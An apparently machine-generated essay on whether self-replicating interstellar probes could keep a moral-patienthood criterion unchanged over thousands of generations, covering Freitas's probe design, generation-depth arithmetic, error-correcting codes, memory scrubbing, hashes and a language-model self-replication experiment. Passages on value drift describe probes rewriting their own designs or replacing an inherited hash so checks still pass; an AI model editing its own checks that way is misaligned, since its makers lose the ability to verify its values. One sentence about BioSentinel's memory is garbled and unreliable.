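# Keeping a Criterion of Moral Status Unchanged in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes

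## What a probe lineage would have to keep unchanged

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that flies to another star, mines moons or asteroids there, builds copies of itself from the material and sends the copies on to further stars. A lineage is a chain of such probes, each built by the one before. Some of the places a lineage reaches may be inhabited, and the makers of the first probe will be too far away, or too long dead, to advise on how to treat the inhabitants. The makers could instead give the first probe a patienthood criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether something a probe meets is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. The question is whether such a rule could last unchanged through millions of years of copying, repair and redesign, and what would change it.

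Nobody has built a self-replicating probe, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from coding theory, mathematical models of manufacture and of probe populations, experiments on AI models and on evolving programs and microbes, the formal theory of agents that can rewrite themselves, and engineering proposals. Each finding needs a separate argument that it applies to probes. *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes* (Cooper, 2014) argues that humanity must take responsibility for what its probes do. Makers can hardly answer for the conduct of a ten-thousandth descendant unless they have some ground for expecting it to follow the rules they gave the first probe.

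### Von Neumann's scheme and the interstellar probe

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, describes his design. The machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that carries a coded description of the other three. The controller first starts the constructor, which follows the tape to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the tape mark by mark without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate. This means the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself. If it did, that description would have to contain another description of itself, and so on without end.

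A criterion of moral status would be stored on the tape with everything else, and the copier would duplicate it without interpreting it. The constructor would separately build the new probe's sensors and processors, which determine how the criterion is applied.

Von Neumann required that his machines be capable of heritable mutation, because he hoped that they would grow more complex over the generations and solve problems too hard for their designers. A change on a machine's tape passes to all its descendants. Most such changes to the constructor or the copier end the line, and he looked for useful changes in the functions a machine performs besides reproducing. A patienthood criterion is one of these functions. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, expects mutation to cause outright failure far more often than improvement, because machines are brittle. That is plausible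 for the machinery of reproduction, but a probe that has lost its criterion can still mine, build and launch, so brittleness would not remove it from the lineage.

Two authors applied the scheme to interstellar probes in 1980. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, sketched a fusion-powered craft of about ten million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, which would reach Barnard's Star in some 50 years and land a 443-tonne "seed" on a small moon of a gas giant. The seed would spend 500 years building a factory, and the factory another 500 building one new probe, so a generation would take about 1,000 years. Freitas offered the design only to show that such a probe is plausible. The scale matters for any rule about living things, because the mining machines would dig a ring-shaped pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius, while other machines drew fuel from the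 planet's atmosphere.

The physicist Frank Tipler used the same idea to argue that no other technological species exists in the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts his reasoning that a species need pay for only enough probes to be sure that one succeeds in copying itself. The copies would then fill the Galaxy within 300 million years at no further cost to the species. Since nobody has seen such a probe here, Tipler concluded that nobody ever sent one. His conclusion is still disputed. Since the makers need to pay for only the first probes, they need not be present, or even exist, at any later stage of the expansion.

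### Text, reading and verdict

Suppose a probe's description contains a criterion and a rule of conduct. The criterion is "treat as a patient any system that accepts a loss to avoid damage, in proportion to what is at stake". The rule is "take no material from a body where a patient lives". An animal that leaves its food to escape heat, and gives up more food as the heat increases, meets the criterion. A valve that shuts at a fixed temperature does not, because it gives nothing up.

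One could object that this criterion excludes any being that suffers but cannot act. It also includes many machines. A probe that burns propellant to dodge debris, and burns more when the threat is graver, would itself count as a moral patient, and the moon where it works would then be closed to other probes. These are objections to the choice of rule. Whether a lineage could keep the rule once chosen is a separate question, and a mistaken criterion would illustrate it equally well.

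Three things could stay the same or change: the written text, which is a string of symbols in the description; the reader's interpretation of that text; and the resulting verdicts, with the conduct that follows from them. The reader is all the hardware and software, including sensors, that turns the text into a judgement about a real thing.

The text is by far the smallest of these. At eight bits a character, its two sentences take up fewer than 1,200 bits, whereas Freitas estimated that the description of his probe and factory would fill about 9 trillion. The sentences leave nearly everything open, including how long a probe must watch a thing before concluding that it accepts no losses, what counts as damage to an organism of a kind nobody has met, and whether the "body" is only the moon or also the planet that supplies the fuel. The reader's design determines the answers, whether deliberately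 or by default.

Suppose that mats of a slow organism live in brine under the ice of such a moon and feed at warm vents. When the water at a vent turns corrosive, they withdraw and go hungry, and they withdraw further the more corrosive it gets. A withdrawal takes two months. The first probe of the lineage carries a reader that compares images over a full year, and it would class the mats as patients. Hundreds of generations later, a probe is short of material for memory chips, so the constructor fits a smaller image store. The reader now compares images over ten days, which is too short for the mats to move visibly. Although the probe's written criterion is still bit-for-bit identical to the first probe's, it finds no patient on the moon and starts to dig.

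Comparing copies of the criterion would not reveal the fault, however many the probe consulted. If the small image store was a makeshift in one probe, the next probe may get the full-sized one again. But if the probe also altered the design in the description, all its descendants will misjudge slow organisms even though their copies of the criterion are perfect.

Conversely, a descendant might store the two sentences in another code or language and still reach the same verdicts, so a bit-for-bit copy is neither enough to keep the verdicts nor strictly necessary. Requiring each descendant to judge everything as the first probe would have judged it is closer to what the makers want. But a descendant with better instruments may recognise a patient that the first probe would have missed, and under this requirement that improvement would count as a fault. Makers who would welcome the improvement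 must accept some changes of verdict and refuse others, and the lineage then needs a way to tell them apart, which the two sentences on the tape do not provide.

A probe's actions can also stop matching its verdicts. It may correctly class the mats as moral patients and still dig, because the program that runs the miners no longer checks the verdict or because that program applies "body" only to the particular ice field rather than the whole moon.

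### Four routes of change

Damage to stored data is the most familiar way the description could change. Cosmic rays, radioactivity inside the probe or heat can flip a bit, and the copier will then reproduce the error. Freitas gave his probe six read-only memory caches, each holding the whole description, with three near the factory and three buried in rock vaults on the far side of the moon. When the factory needs data, its computers read two caches in parallel and check a third if the two differ. Before a new probe leaves, the computers fill six blank caches from at least three of the old ones. He thought the number of viable generations would depend on how stable these stores are. Error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to data so that a machine can find and repair errors, protect against the same damage more efficiently.

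Faults in the constructor or the reader change what the text produces without changing the text itself. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) lists some of the ways materials age in space: tin and zinc grow fine metal whiskers, which can short a circuit, and bare metal surfaces weld together in vacuum. Repair systems age too. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposed that accumulating errors in probe lineages explain why no probe has been found in the Solar System.

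Many such faults should not pass to the next probe. A scratched lens does not scratch the next probe's lens, which is made from the description. The dangerous faults are those in the tools that make and measure other tools. If a constructor's standard of length has shrunk by one part in a thousand, and it uses that standard to set the next constructor's, the offspring starts with the old error and adds another. The description still gives the right number of centimetres, but the centimetre is now the wrong length. A careful designer would tie the unit to something that is the same everywhere, such as the wavelength of a spectral line. Freitas included inspection robots, "verifiers", to check products against the specification, but they are made in the same factory and so could have the same error.

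Self-modification is deliberate change by a probe to its own program or to the design of its successors. Opinion divides on whether a probe needs this ability. *More Recent Developments*, a later chapter of the same history of self-reproducing machines, describes a 1980 NASA study which concluded that a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings must probably be able to reprogram itself to some extent. Ellery thinks engineers can withhold the ability. To escape its programming, a probe would have to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs, and he would prevent this by storing the control programs in read-only form. Yet in the same paper he wants probes that can adapt to unfamiliar star systems, which he says implies a capacity for learning or evolution. The two demands conflict unless whatever a probe learns stays with that probe and never enters the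 description. Even then, a single probe could learn a new reading of the criterion during its thousand years at its site.

Both Tipler and Ellery also wanted the makers to be able to send new designs by radio. Value drift is change in what a lineage pursues or protects that the makers did not decide on, so changes they choose to send would not count as drift. But accepting new instructions by radio leaves a probe open to attack, and it would be of little use to the makers at long range. Some 50 of Freitas's generations would pass before a message reached a probe 50,000 light years away.

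Selection changes the proportions of different kinds of probe without altering any individual probe, so one of the other routes must supply the differences. A probe that obeys the working rule and finds life on a convenient moon must look elsewhere, perhaps in another planetary system, and will leave fewer offspring than one that starts digging at once. The selection cost, written *s*, is the fraction by which obedience lowers the number of offspring per generation. Carl Sagan thought responsible civilisations would not build such probes because the risk that they would evolve apart was too grave, according to Ellery (2024), who disputes this view in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*.

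### How many copyings

All four routes depend on generation depth, the number of copying steps from the first probe to a given descendant. Published and implied figures for this depth differ by a factor of several hundred.

In 2024 Ellery put the number of generations that a lineage needs in order to spread through the Galaxy at only 23. The working for a figure of this size is in his paper of 2022, where the number is 24. Ellery assumes there that every probe produces *r* offspring per generation and goes on doing so, and he computes the population after *m* generations as

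N = (1 + r) + (1 + r)² + … + (1 + r)ᵐ.

With two offspring per generation and 24 generations, the sum is 424 billion, and the first probe has built 48 others by the end. The sum is too large because it counts a surviving probe again in every generation it survives. The final population is just the last term, 3²⁴, or about 282 billion. For 23 generations it is 3²³, or about 94 billion. Both populations are of the order of the number of stars in the Galaxy, so the error changes the depth by a generation or so at most.

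Few of these probes are 24 copyings from the first. In each generation, a third of the probes are older and keep the same depth, while two thirds are new and are one copying deeper than their parents. The average depth therefore rises by two thirds of a copying per generation and reaches 16 after 24 generations.

The calculation leaves out distance. Ellery assumes that the first flights last 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each covers 10 light years. Twenty-four such flights in a straight line cover 240 light years. At his figure for the local density of stars, 0.004 per cubic light year, a sphere of that radius holds roughly 230,000 stars, so 282 billion probes would come to more than a million per star. Either the tripling stops early or the flights become much longer. Ellery does say that progress slows as the neighbourhood fills up, and he bases the total time on how long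 it takes to cross the Galaxy, about a million years. But crossing 100,000 light years in 24 generations would require flights averaging more than 4,000 light years each.

*More Recent Developments* describes an older proposal, made in 1974 by the computer scientist Michael Arbib, that machines might reproduce each time they had travelled a fixed distance, so as to form an expanding sphere of constant density. The number of generations at the edge of the sphere is then the distance from home divided by the length of a hop. With hops of 5 light years, a lineage that travels 50,000 light years, about the radius of the Galaxy, goes through 10,000 generations. At Freitas's 1,000 years per generation, this takes 10 million years.

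Producing a probe for every star would take 23 or 24 rounds of multiplication, but how often a lineage has copied its criterion by the time it reaches a distant star depends on the length of the hops. If probes multiply *k*-fold per generation, *n* is the number of stars, *D* is the distance to the furthest of them and *h* is the longest hop, the greatest depth in the lineage is at least the larger of ln *n* / ln *k* and *D*/*h*. For hops of a few light years, *D*/*h* is far larger.

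The table below applies this to a straight path of 50,000 light years, assuming probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light (Ellery) and spend 1,000 years building at each stop (Freitas).

| Length of hop (light years) | Generations | Flight per hop (years) | Whole journey (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 50 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 5,000 | 100 | 5.5 million |
| 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1.0 million |
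| 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 550,000 |
| 2,174 | 23 | 21,740 | 523,000 |

The loss rate *u* is the chance per generation that a new probe lacks a working criterion. If losses are independent and no lineage ever recovers from one, a fraction (1 − *u*)ᵍ of lineages still has the criterion after *g* copyings. If *u* is one in a thousand, nearly 98 per cent of lineages still have the criterion after 23 copyings, but only about one in 22,000 has it after 10,000. To keep the criterion in 99 per cent of lineages, the makers must hold *u* below about four in ten thousand in the shallow case (23 copyings) and below about one in a million in the deep case (10,000).

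Some of the confidence in the literature depends on the smaller number of generations. Ellery thinks it unlikely that probes would evolve into predators and prey, partly because so few generations suffice to populate the Galaxy. That reason doesn't apply to probes that stop every few light years, which leaves only his other reason, the protection that error-correcting codes give. Others have recently claimed that lineages must fail after a certain number of generations, which Ashworth (2022) disputes in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*. Working out how far probes could spread under such a limit would also require knowing the length of each hop.

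Long hops, however, give a probe's memory and repair systems more time to age. If a lineage makes the crossing in 23 generations, each probe flies for more than 20,000 years between stops, with no moon to supply spare parts. There is no reason to expect the same *u* from it as from a probe that has flown for 50 years.

The number of copyings keeps rising after the probes have filled the Galaxy. One of Freitas's proposals for replacing a worn-out factory was to have its last good probe land at the same site and build a new one, which adds a generation without any travel. A lineage that does this every 5,000 years, the longest factory life he thought conceivable, adds 200 copyings per million years at that site. Ellery mentions that designers could cap the number of replications, much as many living cells stop dividing after a certain number of divisions. A cap would limit the number of generations,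 and the lineage would end when it reached that limit.

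## Coding theory: copying the written criterion without error

Engineers understand damage to stored data better than any other way the criterion could change, because every spacecraft and computer network already has to cope with such damage. The error-correcting codes used to repair it differ in how much extra memory they need and how much damage they can repair.

### From repetition to nested codes

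The simplest code stores every bit three times, and the machine accepts whichever value at least two of the copies share. If each copy flips independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong only when two or three copies have flipped. The probability of that is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

or roughly 3*p*² when *p* is small, so an error rate of one in a thousand falls to about three in a million. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy. NASA's BioSentinel, a small spacecraft for studying the effects of solar radiation on organisms, has flash memory with a 24-bit connection that allows it, as SatNews (2018) reports.

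Richard Hamming published a cheaper method in 1950. He had been running calculations at weekends on the relay computers at Bell Labs, which halted whenever they detected an error and then stood idle until Monday, according to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026). His (7,4) code stores four data bits in seven positions. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and the machine sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of ones:

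- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 1011 occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of the stored word. Positions 3, 5 and 7 hold two ones, which is already an even number, so check bit 1 is 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold three ones, so check bit 2 is 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 hold two ones, so check bit 4 is 0. The stored word is 0110011. If position 5 flips, the word becomes 0110111, and the first and third groups now contain an odd number of ones while the second is still even. The numbers of the two failed check bits, 1 and 4, add up to 5, the position of the damaged bit, and the machine flips it back.

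The method fails when two bits in the same word flip. If positions 5 and 6 both change, checks 1 and 2 fail, and the machine flips position 3, which was correct. The result passes every check, but three of its four data bits are wrong. A machine that uses the check bits only to detect errors would detect any double flip. To correct single flips and still detect double ones, it needs an eighth bit in each word.

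A code's Hamming distance *d* is the smallest number of positions in which two valid words differ. The code can repair *e* errors in a word if 2*e* + 1 ≤ *d*, because the damaged word is then still closer to the original than to any other valid word. Threefold repetition and the (7,4) Hamming code both have a distance of 3, so each can repair one error per word, but repetition stores three bits for every data bit and the Hamming code stores 1.75.

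Reed-Solomon codes, which date from 1960, achieve much larger distances by working on groups of bits. The version common in spacecraft, (255,223), stores 223 bytes of data as 255 bytes, which takes 14 per cent more memory. The encoder treats the 223 bytes as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's value at 255 different points. Two different polynomials of this size can have the same value at no more than 222 points, so any two valid words differ in at least 33 bytes, and the decoder can repair any 16 damaged bytes. A byte counts as one error however many of its bits are flipped, so the code is well suited to bursts of errors and can repair any unbroken run of up to 121 damaged bits.

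The international standard for spacecraft telemetry, as Ellery and Eiben describe it in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), nests one code inside another. The outer code is the Reed-Solomon code just described. The inner code is a convolutional code, which emits two bits for every bit it takes in, computing both from that bit and the six before it. The receiver decodes the inner code first, by finding the data stream that best fits what arrived. Errors in this step usually affect several bits in a row, and the outer code is good at repairing such runs. The Voyager spacecraft used a nested code of this kind to send data home. Designers can add more layers, but each one takes more memory.

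### Shannon's limit

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that noise limits how fast data can pass through a channel but not how reliably. Every channel has a capacity *C*. At any rate *R* below *C*, some code makes the chance of error as small as one likes, provided the blocks of data are long enough. Above *C*, no code can do this. For a radio link of bandwidth *B* and signal-to-noise ratio *S*/*N*, the condition is

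*R* < *C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

A memory is also a channel, which carries data from the time of writing to the time of reading. If each stored bit has flipped with probability *p* by the time a machine reads it, the number of data bits per stored bit must be less than

1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

If 1 per cent of the bits are flipped, the limit is 0.92 data bits per stored bit, and at 10 per cent it is 0.53. At 50 per cent it is zero, because the memory then holds only noise, from which no code can recover the data.

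Ellery and Eiben state the limit in terms of signal energy and write that above it some code can communicate "with zero error". Shannon's result is slightly weaker, because for these channels a code of finite length always leaves some chance of error. Even a small chance per copy can introduce errors into a lineage that makes billions of copies. His proof also gave no practical way to build or decode such codes. Engineers did not come within a fraction of a decibel of the limit until the invention of turbo codes in 1993.

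### The case that coding prevents mutation

The argument that probes need not mutate was made before anyone worked it out in detail. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that the world's computers copy data an enormous number of times every second and that hardly any errors escape detection and correction. He credits Tipler with the underlying point that designers can build restrictions against faulty reproduction into a machine, whereas evolution involves no planning.

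Ellery and Eiben treat the copying of a description from parent to offspring in self-replicating lunar factories as transmission over a noisy channel. They propose protecting the description with several layers of code and perhaps five copies of each instruction. Their plan also included kill switches, such as control over the supply of salt from Earth. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) keeps only the coding as a safeguard for interstellar probes, because people on Earth cannot control a probe's salt supply in another planetary system.

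Ellery made the strongest version of the claim in 2024, writing that coding can prevent mutation "to any arbitrary degree". Organisms use energy to copy accurately because repairing DNA is physical work, whereas repairing a memory only means flipping bits. He suggests deeper coding for critical instructions, such as the number of offspring. A patienthood criterion would be an obvious candidate for the same treatment. A thousand copies of the two-sentence example would need only about 1.2 million bits.

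Ellery and Eiben write that space systems routinely achieve one error in 10⁹ bits and that one in 10¹⁵ is desirable for a replicator. They chose the second figure as a design target so that a million machines would have a combined error rate of 10⁻⁹ for each bit of the description.

If a description has 10⁹ bits and the copier meets the target of 10⁻¹⁵ errors per bit, the chance that a copy contains an error is 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million. The chance rises to about 2 in 100,000 over 23 copyings and to 1 per cent over 10,000. The table compares this case with other sizes and error rates.

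| What the probe copies | Errors per bit | Chance of an error per copy | After 23 copyings | After 10,000 copyings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence criterion (1,200 bits) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹² | 3 in 10¹¹ | 1 in 10⁸ |
| Description of 10⁹ bits | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in a million | 2 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Freitas's description (9 × 10¹² bits) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.9% | 19% | almost certain |
| Description of 10⁹ bits | 10⁻⁹ | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |

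The routine rate is therefore far too high for copying a whole description, and the desirable rate is too high for a description as long as Freitas's. Even where the desirable rate looks low enough, a large population of probes will contain errors. Among 10¹¹ copies of the 10⁹-bit description, about 100,000 contain a new error, and their descendants inherit it. If the population reaches that size in 23 generations and the average probe is 15 copyings from the first, about 1.5 million probes have at least one wrong bit. If the average probe is 10,000 copyings from the first, about a billion do.

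Most of those wrong bits would not affect the criterion. Its two sentences occupy about a millionth of a 10⁹-bit description, and the expected number of new errors in them over 10¹¹ copyings is 0.12. But the description also contains the program that applies the sentences, and an error there could change the verdicts without changing the sentences.

Better codes can lower all these figures. A block in the (255,223) Reed-Solomon code fails only if 17 or more of its 255 bytes are damaged. If a poor copier gets one bit in 10,000 wrong and errors are independent, this happens to about 3 blocks in 10²⁷. Freitas's description would fill some five billion blocks, so roughly one copy in 10¹⁷ would contain an error that the decoder could not repair. Ellery is right about the mathematics of random copying errors, and 10⁻¹⁵ is a modest target.

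The biological evidence supports him less strongly. HOX genes, which lay out an animal's body from head to tail, have changed little in 540 million years, and Ellery and Eiben cite this as a sign that nested coding can greatly slow divergence. But an animal with a badly altered HOX gene usually dies or fails to breed, so natural selection removes the errors however accurate the copying is. No similar process would remove a probe that had lost its patienthood criterion.

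Ellery and Eiben, discussing whether a replicator that cannot evolve counts as alive, also concede that its errors depend on the bit error rate and will eventually occur, so that on one interpretation "we have slowed evolution rather than halted it". Ellery (2025) sounds more confident in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*. He writes that layered coding, together with a cap on the number of generations, prevents the mutations that would make probes diverge and removes the cumulative breakdown that Kowald predicted. For manufacturing errors, he relies instead on precise measurement and calibration.

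### Storage over a million years

A description must also stay intact between copyings. Bits flip even while a memory is idle, and a majority vote works only while most copies of a bit are still right. Spacecraft computers therefore use memory scrubbing, which means periodically reading the whole memory, correcting any errors and writing the result back. The Aerospace Corporation's *Cause bit flip on memory via single event upsets* requires critical spacecraft memories to have error correction with periodic scrubbing.

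Suppose a probe keeps three copies of a 10⁹-bit description, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, the probe compares the copies and corrects each bit by majority vote. The vote gives the wrong result when two copies of the same bit flip in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹². Across the description, that makes 0.003 wrong bits a year, or about 3,000 after a million years. Later votes do not repair these errors, because each mistaken vote overwrites the one correct copy. Comparing the copies less often increases the error rate in proportion, because there is more time for two copies of a bit to flip between votes.

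| Code | Stored bits per data bit | Time between scrubs | Expected damage in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 3 | 1 year | 3,000 wrong bits |
| Three copies | 3 | 1,000 years | 3 million wrong bits |
| Five copies | 5 | 1 year | 0.01 wrong bits |
| Reed-Solomon (255,223) | 1.14 | 1,000 years | 0.03 unreadable blocks |
| Reed-Solomon (255,223) | 1.14 | 1 year | under 10⁻⁴⁰ unreadable blocks |

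Without scrubbing, 43 per cent of the bits would differ from their original values after a million years. By Shannon's limit, recovering the data would then take at least 75 stored bits for every data bit.

The bottom row of the table is an arithmetical result, not a forecast, because something the calculation leaves out would ruin the memory long before then. The row above it is the useful one. A probe on a 20,000-year flight may have little power to spare, and with a strong code it could power up its memory once every thousand years. SmallSat News (2026), a trade publication, warns that triple redundancy triples the power a memory draws, and that each watt of continuous draw on a satellite needs two to four watts of supporting capacity in solar panels, batteries and power electronics. Repairing a memory takes little energy compared with repairing DNA, as Ellery says, but over such a flight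 it still needs a working power supply.

Measured error rates for present-day memory can be far lower than one in a million per year. Teledyne e2v (2025), a chip manufacturer, announced that initial tests of a 16-gigabyte memory for spacecraft suggested error rates below one in 10¹⁴. At that rate, a 10⁹-bit description would suffer one flip in about 270 years if the figure is per bit per day, or in about 11 years if it is per bit per hour. The company intends the memory for low Earth orbit, where the planet's magnetic field deflects some of the cosmic radiation that would reach a probe between the stars.

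Some radiation damage is permanent. In *Technology Dependence of Stuck Bits and Single Event Upsets*, Söderström, Matana Luza and colleagues fired protons at three generations of memory chip from one manufacturer and found both ordinary flips and stuck bits. A stuck bit no longer holds what a machine writes to it, so scrubbing cannot fix it. The decoder can correct for stuck bits for a while, and it can correct more of them if it keeps a map of where they are. The (255,223) code repairs 16 damaged bytes in unknown places but 32 in known ones. As more cells fail, the probe must move the description to new memory, and over a million years it would have to manufacture that memory many times.

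In 2022, Ellery proposed storing the description in magnetic core memory instead of semiconductor chips. Core memory holds each bit as the direction of magnetisation of a small ferrite ring. The Apollo and Space Shuttle computers used it, and radiation disturbs it much less than it disturbs a chip. However, reading a ring erases it, so the machine has to rewrite the bit after each read. For a description that should never change, Ellery prefers core rope, in which a wire passes through a ring to store a 1 and around it to store a 0. Because the wiring itself holds the data, a stray particle cannot change the stored bits.

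The drawback of core rope is its bulk. Ellery gives its density as 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so a description of 10⁹ bits would fill 400 cubic metres. Freitas's 9 trillion bits would fill 3.6 million, the volume of a cube about 150 metres on a side, and even rope ten times as dense would be far too bulky for them. The two-sentence criterion would fit into half a litre. A designer could keep the criterion in core rope and everything else in denser memory. This would protect the text very well, but it would not better protect whatever reads the text.

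Engineers estimate how long data will last on durable media, such as etched metal or laser-marked glass, by heating samples, measuring how quickly the marks fade at several high temperatures, and extrapolating to the storage temperature. A one-year test that stands for a million years has to speed up the decay a millionfold, and the extrapolation holds only if the same process causes the decay when the material is cold. Heating also does not reproduce a million years of cosmic rays. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* notes that Matloff, writing in 2022, considered the stability of computer memory on interstellar flights an unresolved problem.

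### Refusing to build a faulty copy

Detecting an error takes much less redundancy than repairing one, and detection may be enough for a probe, since the parent can discard a bad copy and make another. A checksum is a short number computed from the data by a fixed rule. The parent computes the new copy's checksum and compares it with the correct value. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, suggest using a checksum as an activation key, so that if it is wrong, construction halts, or the new machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

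A well-designed 32-bit checksum misses a random corruption about once in 4.3 billion times. It would almost certainly catch all of the 100,000 faulty copies among 10¹¹, since the expected number missed is 0.00002. A cryptographic hash is a longer checksum, typically of 256 bits, which misses a random corruption about once in 10⁷⁷ times. Unlike with ordinary checksums, nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same hash, so it also helps detect deliberate changes, such as a forged update to the description.

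The source of the correct hash matters more than its length. If each probe computes a new hash from its own description, a probe with a damaged description passes on a hash that matches the damaged description, and every later check succeeds. Each probe therefore has to inherit the first probe's hash unchanged. At 256 bits, the hash would take up a tenth of a litre of core rope. An error in the stored hash would make the parent reject sound copies, which would stop the lineage but not corrupt it.

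The parent should also run the check before the new probe starts. A copying error could disable the offspring's checking program, but a parent with a working checker would detect that error like any other. A faulty probe could get through only if the parent's checker failed in the same generation as the copying error. This check is less effective against a probe that can redesign its successors, since it could replace the inherited hash along with the description.

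A hash also doesn't check the machinery. Freitas and Merkle also discuss the danger that tools could pass their own faults on to the next set of tools. Every description in such a line of probes would still pass the check.

### Shared errors and the decoder

All the very small numbers above depend on errors occurring independently. In the example of three copies that a probe compares once a year, suppose one error in a thousand is shared, meaning that the same event flips the same bit in all three copies. Shared errors then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit per year, over 300 times the rate at which separate errors coincide. After a million years the description contains about a million wrong bits instead of 3,000. Using five or even fifty copies would not help if the shared errors strike all of them.

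Errors of this kind occur in spacecraft electronics. Many spacecraft use chips whose circuits engineers can rewire by loading new data into a configuration memory. A single particle that strikes this memory can alter the circuits themselves, including those that keep redundant parts separate. In *Single-event upset simulation and detection in configuration memory*, Austin, Major and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced faults into such a memory and produced results similar to those of a fault in orbit that had affected several processor cores at once. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 2005 study in which up to 13 per cent of particle upsets in chips of this type could get past triple redundancy.

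Storing copies far apart and on different media reduces the shared fraction. Freitas's vaults on the far side of a moon would survive an accident at the factory, and copies in core rope would survive a burst of radiation that wiped the chips. During a flight, however, one vehicle carries all the copies. Copies made by the same copier can also share its faults, no matter how far apart the probe later stores them.

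The calculations also assume that the decoder works correctly. Its hardware wears out like any other part, which reintroduces Kowald's runaway errors, but decoding can also corrupt data while the hardware is working. If the copier decodes the description, holds it briefly as unencoded data and then encodes it again, a bit that flips in between becomes part of a valid new word, and no later decoder can detect the error. The remedy is to copy the encoded words without decoding them, and to check the decoded copy against the first probe's hash.

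The new probe also needs a decoder before it can read its description, so the parent has to build one. A faulty decoder would turn error-free words into the wrong instructions. The parent can test the decoder on words with known errors planted in them, and because the decoding rule is exact, every answer is either right or wrong. The reader that applies the criterion can't be tested this way, because nobody has a list of correct verdicts about organisms that no one has met.

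### A criterion in learned weights

The coding argument so far has assumed that the criterion is text. In present-day AI systems, a distinction such as that between an animal and a valve usually exists only as a pattern across millions or billions of learned numerical weights. This is partly true of Ellery's design, in which the machines compute with analogue neural networks whose pre-trained weights are stored in core memory.

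A file of weights is a string of bits, so codes and hashes protect it as well as they protect text. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) counts copying the weight file as the only mode of reproduction in which a language model makes an exact copy and so cannot evolve. But the makers can no longer give the criterion special protection, because they cannot say which weights contain it. They would have to protect the entire file equally, and a probe that altered some weights to improve its mining might change the criterion without any sign of it.

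Copying the weights exactly preserves the criterion only if the hardware also responds to them in the same way. Ellery and Eiben want the weights fixed to prevent uncontrolled learning, but they acknowledge that analogue circuits vary in manufacture and that the weights must be adjusted somewhat to compensate. The stored file can then be free of errors in every probe while the circuits that use it differ, and each probe's adjustments become a small, unprotected part of its criterion.

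The greatest losses occur when a new probe has different hardware and the old file will not run on it. The parent might then have to train a new network to imitate the parent's network. Hintze tested this kind of inheritance on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 600 million weights. He first trained the parent to emit a short program, the "genome". This program collects text that the parent generates, builds a child network of the same design with random weights, and trains the child to match the parent's predictions on that text. At intervals the child also trains on the genome itself.

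The child inherited its parent's genome much more accurately than its parent's knowledge. After about a billion tokens (word fragments) of training, most of the genomes the child produced worked, and many were exact. After two billion tokens, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41 per cent, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the final level is uncertain. The child retained more of the facts in which the parent had the highest confidence, and it agreed with the parent less on text unlike the parent's own output.

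The experiment covers one generation of one small model on a limited budget, and a probe's makers could train for longer or add stored examples to the parent's output. The pattern of loss is still a bad sign for a patienthood criterion, because a probe would seldom meet anything that might be a patient, and the hard cases would be least like its ordinary experience. A child probe trained this way could reproduce the two sentences exactly and still apply them differently from its parent.

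Hintze also tracked text through repeated copying without an error-correcting code. Much smaller models memorised a genome containing 100 facts written as questions and answers, and each produced the next genome by sampling from what it had memorised. Selection favoured reproduction that was accurate and used few resources, but did not specifically favour keeping the facts. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had changed, and that generation's model answered 84 of the questions correctly. A code or an inherited hash would have caught such changes in the text, but neither would repair what a child fails to learn, because the child's weights are supposed to differ from the parent's and there is no correct file to compare them with.

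## Models of wear in the machinery that builds and reads

The machines that build a new probe cut, weld and measure with limited accuracy, and some of the tools they make will build the next generation. Errors can therefore accumulate in the tools even if every stored bit stays correct. Biologists studied this problem in living cells long before anyone applied it to probes.

### Orgel's error catastrophe

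A cell makes proteins with ribosomes, large molecular machines that read a working copy of a gene and join amino acids in the order it specifies. Ribosomes themselves contain many proteins, so ribosomes make the parts of new ribosomes. Orgel (1963), in *The maintenance of the accuracy of protein synthesis*, proposed that this loop could kill a cell. A ribosome occasionally inserts a wrong amino acid. If the faulty protein becomes part of another ribosome, that one may make more mistakes than the first, and so on until the cell can no longer produce working proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. (Eigen's error threshold, which concerns mutations in the genes of a competing population, is a different result.)

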